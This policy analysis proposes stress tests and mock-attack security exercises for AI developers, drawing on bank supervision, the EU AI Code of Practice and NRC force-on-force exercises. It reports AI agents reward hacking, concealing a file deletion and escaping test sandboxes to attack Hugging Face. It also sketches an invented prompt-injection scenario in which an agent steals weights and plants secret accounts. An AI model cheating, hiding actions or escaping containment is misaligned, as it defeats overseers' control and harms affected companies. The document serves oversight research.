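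Mehta acknowledges four ways in which AI differs from banking. Capability is not a quantity on a balance sheet that auditors can reconcile. There is no market in which other companies continually reprice a developer's risk. AI capabilities can change in weeks or months, while credit cycles take years, so supervisors have less time to think. And no central bank can rescue the situation after a misaligned system has spread. Mehta also says that the metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and might give false assurance, so the pilot exercises should test them before anyone relies on them. That seems right, but it means that regulators could not yet use the thresholds to pass or fail a real company.

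### What other proposals specify

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, borrows a different part of bank supervision. It imagines federal examiners who work permanently inside a developer, as examiners do at large banks, and therefore know about a new model months before it is finished. A separate federal team would evaluate the model with tests the company has never seen. The team's members would specialise in one kind of risk and test for it at every developer covered. A blueprint from ARI (2026) calls for federal safety standards, government checks that developers meet them, and confidential federal access to information about the automation of AI research. It would apply to only a handful of developers and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

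*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a stress test for financial firms that use AI, rather than for AI developers. Supervisors would examine how similar the firms' models are and what happens when many of them receive the same extreme signal. Firms whose models were too similar would have to hold more capital.

Other plans draw on different regulators. According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration considered a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's June framework is based on aviation. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Quartz (2026) reports that these companies would have to publish summaries of their test results.

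| Proposal | Whom it covers | Parts of a stress test that it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Developers, for their internal models | Sample scenarios, thing tested, illustrative pass marks, consequences, disclosure |
| ARI | A handful of frontier developers | Who runs the tests, thing tested, some disclosure |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* | Financial firms that use AI | Scenario, thing tested, consequence |
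| Anthropic's framework | Large frontier developers | Thing tested, consequence, disclosure |

Pass marks are the hardest part of a proposal to write and are tempting to postpone. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that OpenAI's blueprint gives much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds or methods of measurement.

### What happens when every model gets the same scenarios

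Gray Swan has shown that a tester can give competing AI systems the same scenarios and get scores that can be compared. Its tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to get credit for a task without doing it properly. The company gave agents based on 20 models the same 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that they do not end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

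OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That gap is far too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences may be. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on what testers count as cheating and how much of it they catch. Britain's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

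These scores are for individual models, whereas a bank stress test assesses a whole bank. Google has at least two very different scores, including one for Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and there is no obvious way to combine them. The scores also don't reflect what a company does to limit the damage from cheating. One developer could use a model that often cheats but check its work carefully and give it few permissions, while another could give a model that cheats less access to everything.

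Agents may also behave differently in a company than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if they saw a cheat that had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer that runs its agents in large teams could therefore have far more cheating than a test of individual agents would suggest.

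### An invented test of a developer

This example uses invented figures to trace the consequences of one shock, in which an AI agent operating inside a developer starts working for an attacker. Something comparable happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test's isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

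In the example, a regulator prescribes the same event for every frontier developer. An attacker has hidden instructions in free software that the company's research agent downloads. The agent begins to copy the weights of the company's best model to an outside server. It also creates ten secret accounts so that the attacker can return.

The examiners run a script that has the agent's normal permissions and copies a dummy file the same size as the real weights, so that the weights are not put at risk. A few executives know that the test will take place that month, but not when. Unlike the script, a capable model might notice that staff were watching it and change its approach, so the test probably overstates how well the company would stop a real model.

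The script starts at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. The file is 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and the network lets the agent send out 100 megabytes a second:

*time to steal the weights = 2,000,000 ÷ 100 = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours*

An alarm goes off at 6:30. At 7:10 the engineer on duty decides it is serious and calls the security team, but the last of the file leaves the building about 25 minutes later. The team cuts off the agent at 11:00 and finds eight of the ten accounts by the next morning.

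| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to triage | 1 hour from the first alarm | 40 minutes: pass |
| Dwell time | Less than the time needed to steal the weights, here 5.6 hours | 9 hours: fail |
| Secret accounts found within a day | All ten | Eight: fail |

The regulator can calculate the pass mark for dwell time from the size of the file and the speed of the network, rather than choosing it arbitrarily. To meet it, a developer can respond faster, or raise the limit to 11.1 hours by halving the speed at which agents may send data out. A bank can similarly raise capital or make fewer risky loans. The method works for theft because copying a huge file takes time. An agent that sabotaged the company's monitoring software could do its damage in seconds, so the regulator would need a separate mark for that.

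A developer that fails gets 30 days to write a repair plan and six months to pass a second test with a different scenario. Until it passes, its agents may not write to the systems that train new models, and it may not release a more capable model. The regulator would also need an equivalent of the Treasury's backstop for the 2009 bank stress test, which Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, considers critical to that test's rigour. This might be a team of government security engineers who could start work at the company on the day it failed.

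## What scenarios do EU rules already require developers to write?

The European Union has the closest existing equivalent to such a test. Most leading developers have agreed to write scenarios in which their models cause large-scale harm, and to send a regulator their analysis when they release a model. The developers themselves choose the scenarios and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

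The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to such models. The Act doesn't specify a method, but the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU Code, for short) provides one. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the chapter, which the Commission released in July 2025.

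Signing the EU Code is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and following the EU Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Act itself requires a risk assessment, and only developers that sign the EU Code take on the duty to write scenarios. By early August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

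The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Office can also require a developer to take a model off the market. These powers come from the Act, so they also cover developers that have not signed the Code of Practice.

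### From a risk to a report

Cyber offence, meaning a model's help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, shows how the process works. The developer first compiles a list of systemic risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Whatever else it finds, the list must include four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
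- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, such as using personalised deception to change the beliefs of a large population

Under Measure 2.2, which is a single sentence, signatories "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for every risk on the list. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. The glossary says only that a scenario is one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", and that "appropriate" means roughly suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Measure 2.2 sets no minimum number or severity and does not specify an attacker, although a separate part of the EU Code, on protecting model weights, does define one.

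The developer then evaluates the model and works out the steps that could lead to each scenario. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It can express the estimate in words such as "moderate", in a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or in percentages and euros.

The developer then compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. The developer must also add a safety margin, and it may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the analysis.

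Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report containing the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, the reasons for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can form their own view. The developer does not need the Office's approval to release the model. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

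### What an entry on cyber offence might contain

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written sample documents for developers to adapt. The earlier one, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, follows a draft of the code and contains six cyber-offence scenarios. In one, a worm spreads by itself through critical systems and causes $10–100 billion of damage. In another, an AI system studies a power grid's networks and attacks several substations at once, leaving major population centres without electricity for more than a week.

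The later sample, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), follows the final code and has two measurable tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the first tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert 8 hours, and the second when it can do the same for 40-hour challenges. METR warns that the safeguards it lists for each tier may not be sufficient.

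The entry below combines METR's power-grid scenario and tiers with invented figures.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group uses the model to attack several substations at once, and large cities lose power for more than a week |
| Pathway | The group gets past the model's safeguards, breaks into the grid operator's network, reaches the control systems and prevents a quick repair |
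| Evaluation | Without its safeguards, the model solves half of the challenges that take an expert 24 hours |
| Estimate | A chance of 1 in 5,000 each year of causing €10 billion of damage |
| Acceptance | The model is above the first tier and below the second |
| Decision | Release, with identity checks for advanced hacking help, monitoring of users, and filters |

The developer gets its estimate by multiplying four chances. There is a 20% chance that a capable group tries this in a given year, a 10% chance that it gets past the safeguards, a 5% chance that it then reaches the control systems, and a 20% chance that the power stays off for more than a week:

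*annual probability = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000*

The developer would have little evidence for most of these numbers. If the group had a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, the answer would be 1 in 1,000.

The safety margin matters just as much. The developer might multiply the 24 hours by some factor to allow for the possibility that skilled users will get more out of the model than its own testers did. A factor of 1.5 gives 36 hours, which keeps the model below the second tier, but a factor of 2 gives 48 hours, which puts it above. METR's sample would then limit the model's hacking abilities to highly vetted users and require security that could stop sophisticated state-backed thieves. The EU Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so either factor might be defensible.

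The choice of scenario can also affect how difficult the evaluation is. Evaluators must be able to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so the evaluation is easier if the attacker is a teenager than if it is a well-funded gang. But evaluators must use state-of-the-art methods in any case, which limits what a developer could gain by choosing a scenario with weak attackers.

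### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

A signatory must also have qualified outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk. They must not depend on the signatory financially or operationally, or answer to its management. They need expertise in the risk and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The signatory must give them adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

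One of the two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model which the developer has good reason to consider safe. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different scenario or know of another reason to think the model is riskier. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because it usually scores higher than its predecessors.

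The other exemption applies when a developer has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. The developer may still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report why no outside evaluator took part.

When outsiders do take part, their task is to evaluate the model. The EU Code does not require them to check whether the developer's scenarios are severe enough or its tiers strict enough.

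### How much this resembles a stress test

Banks in a stress test all face the same recession, but two signatories might write very different scenarios about the same risk. One could study a power cut that lasts a few hours in one city, and the other a power cut that lasts a week in five cities. If both judged their risks acceptable, nobody could tell from those judgments which model was safer.

The signatories also set their own pass marks, whereas a bank cannot choose its minimum capital ratio. Each AI developer writes its own tiers, decides what safeguards each tier requires, and judges whether it has met those requirements. It has to justify these choices, and the AI Office can challenge them. But a model that exceeds the highest tier does not fail, because the developer can add a higher tier with more safeguards.

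The EU Code requires more analysis of likelihood than a stress test, which would assume that the criminal group had got past the safeguards and examine how the company responded. The Code also sets duties on security and incident reporting, but it does not require developers to act out their scenarios in a timed exercise.

Likelihood estimates help in deciding which dangers deserve the most effort, but they also let a developer dismiss a severe scenario as too improbable to justify blocking a release. The developer can't make that argument if a regulator prescribes the event, though it can still complain that the event is absurd.

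### What outsiders can see, and what the AI Office has checked

A developer can comply with the EU Code without publishing any of its scenarios. It sends the full report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers' published frameworks tend to describe abilities rather than events. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, put a model in its "high" category for cybersecurity if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Like METR's 8 hours, that is a tier, without a specific attacker, victim or account of what follows the attack.

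Only the AI Office can examine the complete reports, and it has just begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the Act. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). None of the questions she described asked whether the scenarios were severe enough.

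The Office would need many skilled people to judge that. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The 2009 bank test needed a larger team, even though its examiners worked from common scenarios.

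The first real dispute over compliance will probably concern models that escaped from tests, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic has reported similar incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The first formal cases could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). There is no official ruling yet on whether any developer's scenarios are adequate.

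Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases. The EU Code has a related weakness, which is that a developer must complete the full process, including scenarios, only before it puts a model on the market. Lighter evaluations can be enough during development, so a model could escape from a test before its developer had finished analysing how that might happen.

### Should developers go on writing the scenarios?

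Besides knowing their own unreleased models, developers can revise their scenarios quickly. A signatory must update its report if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting a risk. The drafters' examples include a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model at another company. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer with comparable agents would have had grounds to reconsider its scenarios without waiting for an annual test. Varied scenarios also offer some safety, because one company may think of a danger that another overlooks, whereas a single official scenario would leave every company with the same gaps.

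Developers have an incentive to write mild scenarios, and they can do so in good faith because the word "appropriate" leaves plenty of room for optimism. The vague wording also makes the duty hard to enforce. The AI Office could easily show that a developer had written no scenario for loss of control. But to show that a scenario was too mild, it would have to argue about plausibility with the people who know the model best, and it has no official example to point to. A lax reading could also matter outside Europe, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape what other countries expect of developers.

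The AI Office could address much of this by writing a few scenarios of its own. The EU Code already requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the Office or the Scientific Panel when they identify and model risks. The Office could publish a scenario such as the week-long power cut and ask all signatories to analyse it alongside their own scenarios. The answers would be comparable, and developers could still look for dangers that officials had missed.

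That would still fall short of a supervisory stress test. Signatories would have to consider the official scenario, but they would still set their own acceptance tiers. The Office's power to evaluate also covers models rather than the companies that develop them, so it would probably need new legal authority to time a developer's staff responding to an attack.

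## Could developers' security be tested the way nuclear plants are?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already does to nuclear plants much of what the EU's AI Office has no authority to do to AI developers. It defines an attacker, called the design basis threat, that plants must be able to defeat. It then tests them with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team mounts a mock attack and the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last updated in 2020, that it knew of no other federal regulator that ran such exercises at private companies' sites.

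A similar exercise could test whether thieves could steal a developer's model weights. The NRC's definition of the attacker is harder to copy, because it requires plants to defeat only attackers that private guards could reasonably be expected to stop. The same limit for AI would exclude foreign governments, which are probably the most capable thieves.

### How the NRC defines the attacker

The NRC's regulations have included design basis threats since 1979. Power plants must defend against sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel facilities must also prevent the theft of material that could be used in a bomb. The public text, *Purpose and scope* in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), describes the attackers in general terms. They are well trained and willing to die, and may come in several groups or have an accomplice among the staff. The text also covers vehicle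 bombs, an internal threat and a cyber attack.

The NRC keeps the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons in separate secret documents, which it shows only to people with clearance and a need to know. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), officials review the threat periodically with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and they can update the secret documents without amending the regulation if the changes stay within its terms. Some critics called this secret rulemaking. The agency replied that the public text contains everything legally binding and that the secret documents are only guidance. Still, the number of attackers must greatly affect whether a plant can defend itself, and the public cannot comment on it.

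The biggest revision followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April 2003 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a tougher threat. In 2005 Congress told the agency to consider 12 further factors, including suicide attacks, help from several insiders, and threats from the water and the air. The final rule came out in March 2007. It added attacks by several groups at once, waterborne bombs and cyber attacks, but not attacks by aircraft, which the NRC thought airports and airlines were better placed to prevent. The agency also declined to assume a force of 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001, and pointed out that the US government's terrorism report had counted the 2001 attacks as four separate hijackings.

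The threat has an upper limit, because the NRC includes only attackers that it thinks a private guard force could stop. Some commenters suspected that the limit was meant to save the industry money. The NRC answered that it may not legally consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, and that the limit exists because only the military and the police may use the most powerful weapons. An older NRC rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, also excuses plants from preparing specifically for attacks by the country's enemies. It dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

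### How a mock attack runs

The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. Before 2001 it visited each plant about once every eight years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After that it visited each plant once every three years. Congress wrote the three-year interval into law in 2005 and required the agency to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

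Inspectors make two visits. In the first week they tour the site, study the plant's defence plan and play out attacks on a mock-up. They then choose scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of the US special forces. The mock attackers turn these scenarios into a detailed plan. The inspectors approve it and pass it to the plant so that its staff can prepare the simulations and the referees' instructions. The mock attack takes place two weeks later (three from 2027). The plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second force of guards fights the attackers with blanks and laser equipment.

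The attackers win if they reach and "destroy" a complete target set. That is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core severely or expose the spent fuel. If a target set consisted of three pumps, the attackers would need all three. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives these results for 2025:

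| Result | Meaning | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their strategy and protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant's strategy failed | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise itself | 0 |

Bad weather and a lapse in government funding led to the cancellation of three more.

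A plant that fails must strengthen its defences straight away, with temporary measures if necessary, and then correct the underlying weakness. But the NRC grades the failure as "Green", its lowest level of significance, and takes no further action once the plant has fixed the problem. Higher grades can bring extra inspections or even an order to shut down. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to Green findings.

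"Very low significance" is an odd grade for a simulated core meltdown. But any single result should be treated with caution because, as NRC staff point out, time-outs and other artificial features of the exercises can distort how guards perform. An older NRC page, *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, even said that the exercises "are not pass/fail inspections". So the nuclear system has a clear criterion for failure but a mild consequence for it. A bar on releasing new models, as in the invented examples above, would be much harsher.

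### Do the exercises find anything?

Plants used to fail the exercises often. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998, and that mock attackers caused a simulated meltdown at 27 of them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has followed the programme for more than two decades and puts the failure rate now at 5 to 10% of plants a year. The exercises probably contributed to the improvement, but plants also had to add guards and barriers after 2001, and the format of the exercises has changed.

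The best evidence for copying the method comes from a background paper by NRC staff. They report that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents, even at plants already inspected several times. An AI regulator that only read developers' security policies would presumably miss similar weaknesses.

One exercise every three years is a small sample. Suppose a plant would fail to stop one in five of the mock attacks the NRC might stage. It would still pass each exercise 80% of the time, and on average it would fail once every 15 years. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff asked for two exercises per visit, partly because a single attack can end quickly or test only one route into the plant. The commissioners kept the number at one.

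### Advance notice and the industry's attackers

Plants receive the attack plan weeks before the exercise and can challenge anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. In a letter to the NRC, Lyman accepted that plants need some time to prepare for new tactics safely, but warned that "people will talk" and that guards who learn of a tactic early can train for it. The agency does not publish the schedule, but it has practical reasons for giving plants notice. They must find enough guards for two forces and ensure that real guards do not mistake the mock attackers for terrorists.

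Advance notice of a test makes a pass less informative and a failure more worrying. Lyman writes that the plants that failed by 1998 did so even though they had strengthened their security before the tests.

The mock attackers are not fully independent either. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages one of the NRC's two teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. In 2004 the institute gave the work to Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so some of the plants it tested were its own customers. To address this, NRC inspectors and special-forces advisers watch the attackers for poor preparation and conflicts of interest, and the agency has traditionally written the scenarios and supplied the laser equipment.

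### The changes of 2026

The NRC is now giving up some of these protections. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked it to stop leading exercises. In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed smaller changes. They wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they thought had encouraged a win-or-lose attitude and disputes over scenarios. They also wanted to stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. Plants could write the detailed scenario, but the NRC would choose the targets and the attackers' abilities and would have to approve the scenario. A scoring system developed by the industry would limit how difficult a scenario could be. The staff conceded that people might see these changes as weakening the regulator's independence and the plants' accountability.

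In April the commissioners approved most of the proposal and went further. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will switch to observing a single exercise conducted by the plant after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that the conflict of interest violates the agency's mandate from Congress.

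Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would never hand over all control and would still pick the target. He also expects the scenarios to become more realistic because plants know their own buildings. The NRC told the Bangor Daily News (2026) that the update reflects the strong security already in place.

Groom has a point about realism, and people may admit mistakes more readily when they aren't being graded. But a plant that designs and runs its own test can avoid the weaknesses it knows about, and observers may not notice. This is a warning for AI, because Congress had required regular exercises and protection against conflicts of interest, and the NRC still concluded that it could let plants run the exercises. A law on AI developers would need to state who chooses the scenario, who employs the attackers and who declares the result.

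The commissioners also cut cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. These inspections are the part of the nuclear system most relevant to AI. According to an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), guidance for plants lists 147 security controls, and the inspections verify compliance with the rules. Of the 55 operating plants, 54 based their plans on a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute. In 2025, cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants. The NRC expects the number to fall as plants gain experience. The NRC tests guards with mock attacks but checks computers mainly against a list. Because a developer's weights are on computers, an AI regulator would need to test computer security with mock attacks.

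### Attackers and security levels for AI

AI already has something like a set of design basis threats. RAND published five security levels in 2024, each corresponding to a category of attacker. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop most attacks by that category of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
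| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND published the kind of figures on attackers' resources that the NRC keeps secret. An authority could use them to design a test in which it hires ten professionals, gives them $1 million and several months, and sees whether they get the model weights. But RAND's security levels are recommendations, and no company has to submit to such an attack.

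A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), considered how to make developers adopt security standards. It examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such systems work less well when any of four elements is weak: the organisation in charge, the requirements, the checks on compliance, or the penalties. It then sketched four options for AI.

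The toughest option would need a new law. A federal institute would set standards, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to protect their weights from sophisticated state-backed attackers. Hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could run periodic penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. A developer with critical security failures might get 30 days to fix them and could be fined if it didn't. The institute could also halt a developer's training runs for severe or repeated violations.

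This comes close to a force-on-force exercise. It specifies the attacker, requires a test and carries serious penalties. But the test itself has no pass mark, because the institute would use the results to recommend improvements. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to give the most security and to burden the industry the most. Two of the others, a certificate for selling to the federal government and an industry-run certification scheme, would rely on vulnerability scans and outside auditors. The last is voluntary, although it could give developers more access to government penetration testers.

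The EU Code requires each signatory to set a "security goal" stating which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The signatory decides how strong to assume these attackers are and whether to add foreign governments. Signatories are also expected to check their defences, for example by having experts attack them, but they arrange these checks themselves.

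| | Does it name an attacker? | Does it require a test against that attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC rules | Yes, with the details secret | Yes, a mock attack every three years |
| RAND's 2024 levels | Yes, five categories | No, the levels are advice |
| Government-enforced option in Mitch and colleagues | Yes, sophisticated state-backed attackers | Yes, but it is only a proposal |
| EU Code | The developer names its own | The developer arranges its own checks |

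Work on technical standards has continued in 2026 with a standard for RAND's fifth level and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft guide to AI data centres, SP 800-239. These could give examiners a better idea of what good defences look like. Neither is a law, so a regulator could not use them alone to make a developer face a mock attack.

### What an AI regulator could copy

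The split between a public outline and secret details would suit AI well. The public outline might describe a team of ten attackers with $1 million, six months, an accomplice on the staff and control of one of the company's AI agents. The attackers' tools and entry point would stay secret, and officials could change them as often as they liked. Developers would know how strong their defences had to be without knowing where the attack would come from.

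A regulator could also borrow the idea of a target set. For theft, this would be a complete copy of the weights outside the company and anything else a thief needed to run the model. If attackers reached the weights but got only part of the file out, the result would be "marginal". The examiners could use a dummy file, as in the earlier example.

When the Energy Department tests security at government nuclear sites, its assessors pick from a catalogue of scenarios that officials have already approved for each site, according to the NRC staff's background paper. An AI regulator with such a catalogue could start a test within days of learning about a new model, and could choose the scenario at random so that nobody at the company would know which one to expect.

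Staffing should be manageable. The NRC budgets about 393 inspector hours for each of its mock-attack inspections. At that rate, testing five frontier developers once a year would take 1,965 hours, or about one inspector's working year. The attackers would need much more time, since a realistic operation might keep ten skilled hackers busy for months. The regulator should employ the hackers itself, because a team supplied by the developers would have the same conflict of interest as the team the nuclear industry supplies.

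### Stolen weights leave nothing missing

Physical objects have some built-in protection against theft. When the NRC considered a plant in South Carolina that was to test fuel containing plutonium, it noted that each fuel assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. A thief would have had trouble carrying one away, and the plant's staff would have noticed that it was missing. Model weights, by contrast, are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so a developer that has never discovered a theft may have missed one.

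A test can help to measure this blind spot. Suppose that over a year testers secretly copy ten dummy files and the company notices six of the thefts. Its detection rate is about 60%. If it also discovered three real thefts that year, the best guess for the true number is

*3 ÷ 0.6 = 5*

so two probably went unnoticed. The real figure could easily be higher, since the best thieves may be harder to spot than the testers. Even so, the regulator would learn something that it could not get from the company's own records.

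### Attacks that last for months

A nuclear exercise takes place in a known week, and the attackers have to come to the plant. Someone trying to steal a model's weights can work from another country, fail repeatedly and come back months later with a new method. An announced week of mock hacking would test the company when it is most alert.

The NRC's reasons for giving notice mostly don't apply to AI developers. Testing a developer's security doesn't require a second guard force or involve live ammunition, so an AI regulator could run a test for six months and tell only a few executives. Those executives would still need a way to stop the test if it disrupted customers, or if staff began to confuse the testers with a real intruder. The risk of confusion is greater than at a power plant, because a large developer is probably under some kind of attack all the time.

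### AI models as insiders

The design basis threat includes an insider, and plants respond by screening employees and restricting their access. Developers can do the same with their human staff, but they also give AI agents access to their code and computers. The EU Code already treats a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages the company's work as a kind of insider threat, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that the danger is real.

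An AI agent has no criminal record or bank account for an investigator to check. It may also have thousands of identical copies, and if an attacker can persuade one to help, the others would probably help too. The NRC's exercises assume a small number of human accomplices. A test for AI developers would have to let the attackers take over a whole class of agents, so that examiners could check whether the company can cut them all off and still have enough working tools to defend itself. A model might behave differently if it recognised the test, so examiners would learn more about the company's controls than about whether the model would help a real attacker.

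### Who should have to stop a foreign government?

The NRC can limit how strong an attacker a plant must be able to repel because the government is supposed to deal with anything worse. A foreign army's assault on a reactor would be an act of war, and the armed forces would respond. In 2007, however, the commission told commenters that a fixed boundary between a plant's duties and the government's was neither possible nor desirable, and that guards facing a stronger enemy would be expected to keep fighting, though less effectively.

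This arrangement would work badly for model weights. A government can steal them quietly and deny it. The developer's own security team may be the only people able to notice the theft, and no army is standing by to help them. If a regulator excluded from the test every attacker that a private company could not reliably beat, it would probably exclude RAND's fifth category and perhaps much of the fourth. Developers could then pass while remaining vulnerable to the thieves best able to use the weights.

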